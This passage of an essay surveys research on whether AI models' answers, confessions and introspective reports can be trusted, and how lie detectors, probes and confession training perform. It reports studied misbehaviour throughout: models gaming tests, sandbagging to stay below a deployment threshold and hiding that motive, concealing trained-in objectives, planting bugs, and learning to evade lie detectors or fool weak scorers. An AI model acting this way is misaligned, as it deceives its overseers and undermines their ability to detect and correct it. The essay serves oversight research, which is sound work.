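The first condition can fail because a habit may consist of many small tendencies that the model never represents as a habit. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. The second condition failed when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. The fourth condition fails in the vault example, where the human simulator reports whatever a person watching the video would believe.

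The third condition fails when models hide censored facts or recognise a test without saying so, and it can also fail in ordinary conversation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began the model's reply with a choice of the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet the model argued for that option in 88 percent of cases. When they began its reply with a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

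Honesty secures only the third condition, so an honest model can still fail to warn anyone.

### Why a lie detector misses a sincere mistake

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, which is saying what you believe, from accuracy, which is believing what is true. A lie detector checks for a conflict between a model's statement and its belief. If the coding model believes that it doesn't cheat, even a perfect lie detector would pass its "no", because the answer matches the belief.

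Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give a possible example of this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They showed models questions in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. One model was asked how best to record the size, number and weight of fish, and it chose the starred answer, "a graph", over the correct "a chart". It explained that a graph suits comparisons of quantities and didn't mention the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but suggest that the process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the star's influence. If so, training the model to flag such answers means trying to teach it to report a fact it can't reach.

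They also point out that a lie detector only scores assertions. A progress report that leaves out a failed test may contain no false sentences.

Lie detectors are also hard to test, because the researcher must know what the model believes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) note that many of these difficulties apply equally to asking a model whether it has just lied.

### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

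A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much an overseer can learn from an answer. Suppose 10 percent of models have some hidden problem. A model with the problem reports it 40 percent of the time when asked, and a model without it gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. (If each of the four conditions held in four out of five cases where the earlier ones held, the reporting rate would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.) For 1,000 models:

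| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Doesn't have it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

probability of a problem after "yes" = 40 / 49 ≈ 82%

probability of a problem after "no" = 60 / 951 ≈ 6%

A "yes" raises the probability that a model has the problem from 10 to 82 percent, which justifies an investigation, but a "no" lowers it only to 6 percent. For a "no" to lower the probability to 1 percent, models with the problem would have to report it about 91 percent of the time. The practical question is how far training can raise that rate without causing many false alarms.

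### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one attempt to get honest answers, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model can be rewarded both for an answer that cheats and for admitting that it cheated.

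A model might learn to fool the second scorer too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier than fooling it. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking them, so trying to trick them earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead show how it tricked the tests. If the scorer accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

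In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting scored both the letter and the confession. The model learned to add "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the scorer became worse at catching failures. But the confessions became more accurate over the same training, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

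Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess at an average rate of 4.4 percent. If this is a share of all answers, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. For example, a model that misbehaved in half of its answers would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These are failures of the first condition, and rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't fix them.

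After further training, the model's confessions more often stated outright that its bad behaviour had broken an objective. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low. The model had been given text stating that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. Its confessions often disclosed that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an overseer would probably care more about the motive than about the wrong answers. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly about what it is asked but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

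A comment on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that an admission comes with evidence a scorer can check, while a confession that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original answer. The argument that honesty is easier therefore works well for admissions but poorly for denials. Better confessions would still reveal more problems, but the scorer can't teach a model to admit things that neither it nor anyone else could detect.

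### Training dishonest models to be candid

Unlike OpenAI's experiment, a comparison by Anthropic researchers started from models trained to hide something. It used 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the models were honest 27 percent of the time on average. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly even when a prompt encouraged deception, on topics unrelated to the tests, raised this to 52 percent. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest.

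The researchers also tried to train a separate honest persona into the models, but it did worse than simpler training and prompting. This is some evidence against assuming that a special channel for honest answers will stay honest, although OpenAI trained its confessions differently.

*Spilling the Beans* trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes, then gave it hidden objectives and questioned it about them. The score for detecting whether the model had a hidden objective rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the objectives, so the training changed only its reports.

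But training a model to admit a secret behaviour can remove the behaviour. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* applied the same kind of training to models that secretly followed an encoded instruction. Afterwards, the models often stopped following the instruction but still claimed to follow it. A scorer that compares this false claim with the original secret counts it as an honest confession. Anthropic's comparison included some models of this type and didn't report whether they still followed their instructions, so the rise from 27 to 52 percent may be partly an artefact.

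### Training models to report what they have learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to answer a broader question, which is what their own training had taught them. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned each to behave in a known way, such as bringing up tidal pools or downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small set of added weights, the introspection adapter, that made every copy describe its own behaviour. In the notation of *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a copy has the original weights θ₀ plus a change τ:

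weights during questioning = θ₀ + τ + adapter

The adapter stays the same while τ varies, so it can't succeed by memorising one answer. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers then applied the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

On AuditBench, an investigating agent with the adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that uses a model's internals. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though they had been trained not to confess. On a copy of the model that exploits supposed flaws in its reward model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 odd habits, while the model reported two without it. But the model never stated the aim behind these habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

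False alarms are the adapter's main weakness. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0 percent of responses mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent on similar models that don't underperform. One such response would raise the probability of a problem from the 10 percent used above to only about 19 percent. When the researchers applied the adapter to the original Llama, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's own training examples.

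It also had more trouble with behaviours that were already in the model the researchers built the copies from. For two of AuditBench's behaviours, 22 and 26 percent of responses described the behaviour when the researchers added it after training the adapter, compared with 8 and 10 percent when the starting model already had it. A developer would therefore find it harder to detect a flaw that all its models share.

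Much smaller additions also helped. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in Qwen3-14B. Shenoy and colleagues take this to mean that the information was already in the model and that a small change was enough for the model to report it. They don't claim that the reports are introspection in the strict sense.

A later method builds a separate adapter for each model, using the dataset that model was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven implanted behaviours. It detected all seven and produced about half as many invented reports as introspection adapters, which missed some of the behaviours and consistently described a wrong one instead. The method is more practical for developers than for outside auditors, who often lack the training data.

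### Training what a model would say if interrupted

All these methods change what a model says when asked. In a method they call counterfactual reflection training, Gurnee and colleagues tried to use such training to change how a model behaves without being asked. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things on reflection should also change its reasoning.

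Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Claude's training, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start each one, and stopped it at a random point. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. The researchers then deleted the principles and trained the model only on its answers, not on finishing the tasks.

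In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code, then asked for a progress report. The other gave it a role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients pay more. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for full deception:

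| | Planted bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethics-related directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-lens before the model answered. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words like these, most of the improvement on the planted bug disappeared. Removing them didn't change the untrained model's score on the planted bug, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop. On the deceptive roles, removing them made the untrained model worse too, so only part of the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 is evidence that the training worked through those directions.

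This is good evidence that a model's disposition to say something can affect its behaviour even when the model never says it. But a model trained to write reflections based on its developer's principles will probably write another good one when an overseer asks. That answer is weak evidence of the model's values unless its behaviour has also changed, as it did here.

### Deception probes compared with questions

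If an overseer can't rely on a model's answer, a probe might detect that the answer is a lie. A widely used kind, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is trained on the activations of a model told to be honest or to deceive. Its developers reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest text. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the code that set the threshold and found that the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

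They also built a probe that reads the model's activation where it answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" A third detector uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. A fourth is another language model that reads the transcript, including the chain of thought.

The researchers tested these detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hide something. For evidence that the trained models were lying, they kept only responses whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. One model, based on Cywiński and colleagues' gender secret, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French but denies knowing whether the user is a woman. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.50.

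| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model reading the chain of thought | – | 0.82 |

The last result partly follows from the study's design, because the researchers had selected for lies that showed in the chain of thought. Apollo's probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer 75 percent of the time, but its threshold no longer separated them. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 when a prompt gave the model the same secret about gender, which suggests that fine-tuning, more than the kind of secret, made the lies hard to detect.

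Simply asking a large model often works better. Hopkins and colleagues pressured models into contradicting what they had said when asked neutrally. When prompted to judge these transcripts, Qwen3-235B ranked lies above truths 98 to 99 percent of the time. Fine-tuning smaller Gemma models to detect lies raised their score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had trained on, but they scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

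That last result suggests that a good reader of transcripts can catch such lies without privileged access. It also means the 98 percent may not carry over to lies that leave no trace in the text. In Anthropic's comparison, which used models built to be dishonest, asking a model to classify its own statements scored 0.82. The best method, which put the question to a model trained for honesty, scored 0.88. Probes and steering did worse than these simple methods there too.

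### How far to rely on answers

Asking takes little effort, and it works on models whose internals an overseer can't see. It also seems to improve as models do. Across 31 open models, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors worked better on the more capable ones. An introspection adapter's success on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 38 percent with a very small Qwen3 model to 77 percent with one that has 14 billion weights. Answers are often sufficient because an overseer who wants to prevent harm doesn't always need to know what a model believes. For example, a confession that leads someone to a faked test result is useful whether or not it came from introspection.

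But these improvements were found on problems whose answers the researchers already knew. Cooney and colleagues measured the trend with capability only on lies that models were prompted to tell, and detectors did much better on these than on lies that models were trained to tell. A more capable model may also be better at predicting which false answers a grader will accept.

The main argument against relying on a model's answers, that its failure to report a problem proves little, holds only when the question often misses the problem. If a method had caught 95 percent of a certain kind of cheating in realistic tests, a "no" about that kind of cheating would be good evidence that it hadn't happened. But such a figure is hard to get for problems that nobody has seen yet.

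Another argument is that training can teach a model to give reassuring reports, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment left more of its cheating unmentioned when its written reasoning was put under pressure. Lie detectors have the same problem if developers train models against them. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that this training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

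A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34 percent in models with 1 billion weights to 14 percent in models with 405 billion. But when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model, the detector could flag too many honest answers for reviewers to check. Training can therefore make a model's reports more truthful, but only within limits that researchers are still working out.

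FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring only a model's outputs has structural limits, and that methods that read its internals are more promising. The results on trained lies don't yet support this. Reading internals is still worth doing because it can fail for different reasons than asking the model.

### Evidence that would justify trust

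Using different methods helps because they fail in different ways. In the calculation above, if five checks each caught 40 percent of problems, with independent errors, and all five came back clean, the probability of a problem would be about 0.9 percent. If all five checks missed the same 60 models, the last four would find nothing new and all 60 would stay undetected. Asking one question in five wordings is closer to the second case. A probe and a question both fail if the model doesn't represent the problem at all, so at least one check should look for the harmful behaviour itself.

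An overseer would also need to know how often each check fails, which requires testing it on models that have the kind of problem it is meant to detect. Some of these should be models that another team has trained to defeat the check. Cooney and colleagues recommend such contests but haven't yet run one for their detectors. The tests should also include models without the problem, because a check that flags every model is useless to the overseer. The developer should keep at least one check out of training so that the model can't learn to pass it there.

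The best support for a particular answer would be an experiment showing that the answer depends on the relevant internal state. If researchers give a copy of the model the problem they are asking about, and the copy answers "yes" even after training that discourages confession, then the original model's "no" is some evidence that it doesn't have the problem. Introspection adapters come closest to this so far, but they miss some behaviours and report others that the model doesn't have.

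How much of this evidence is needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a coding assistant whose work people review anyway, confessions and spot checks may be enough. Cooney and colleagues write that a safety case might need a stronger claim, such as at least 95 percent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal, and they conclude that current lie detectors are far from supporting claims like that. In the calculation, a "no" brings confidence that there is no problem close to that threshold, at 94 percent, but adds only 4 points to the 90 percent confidence held before the question.
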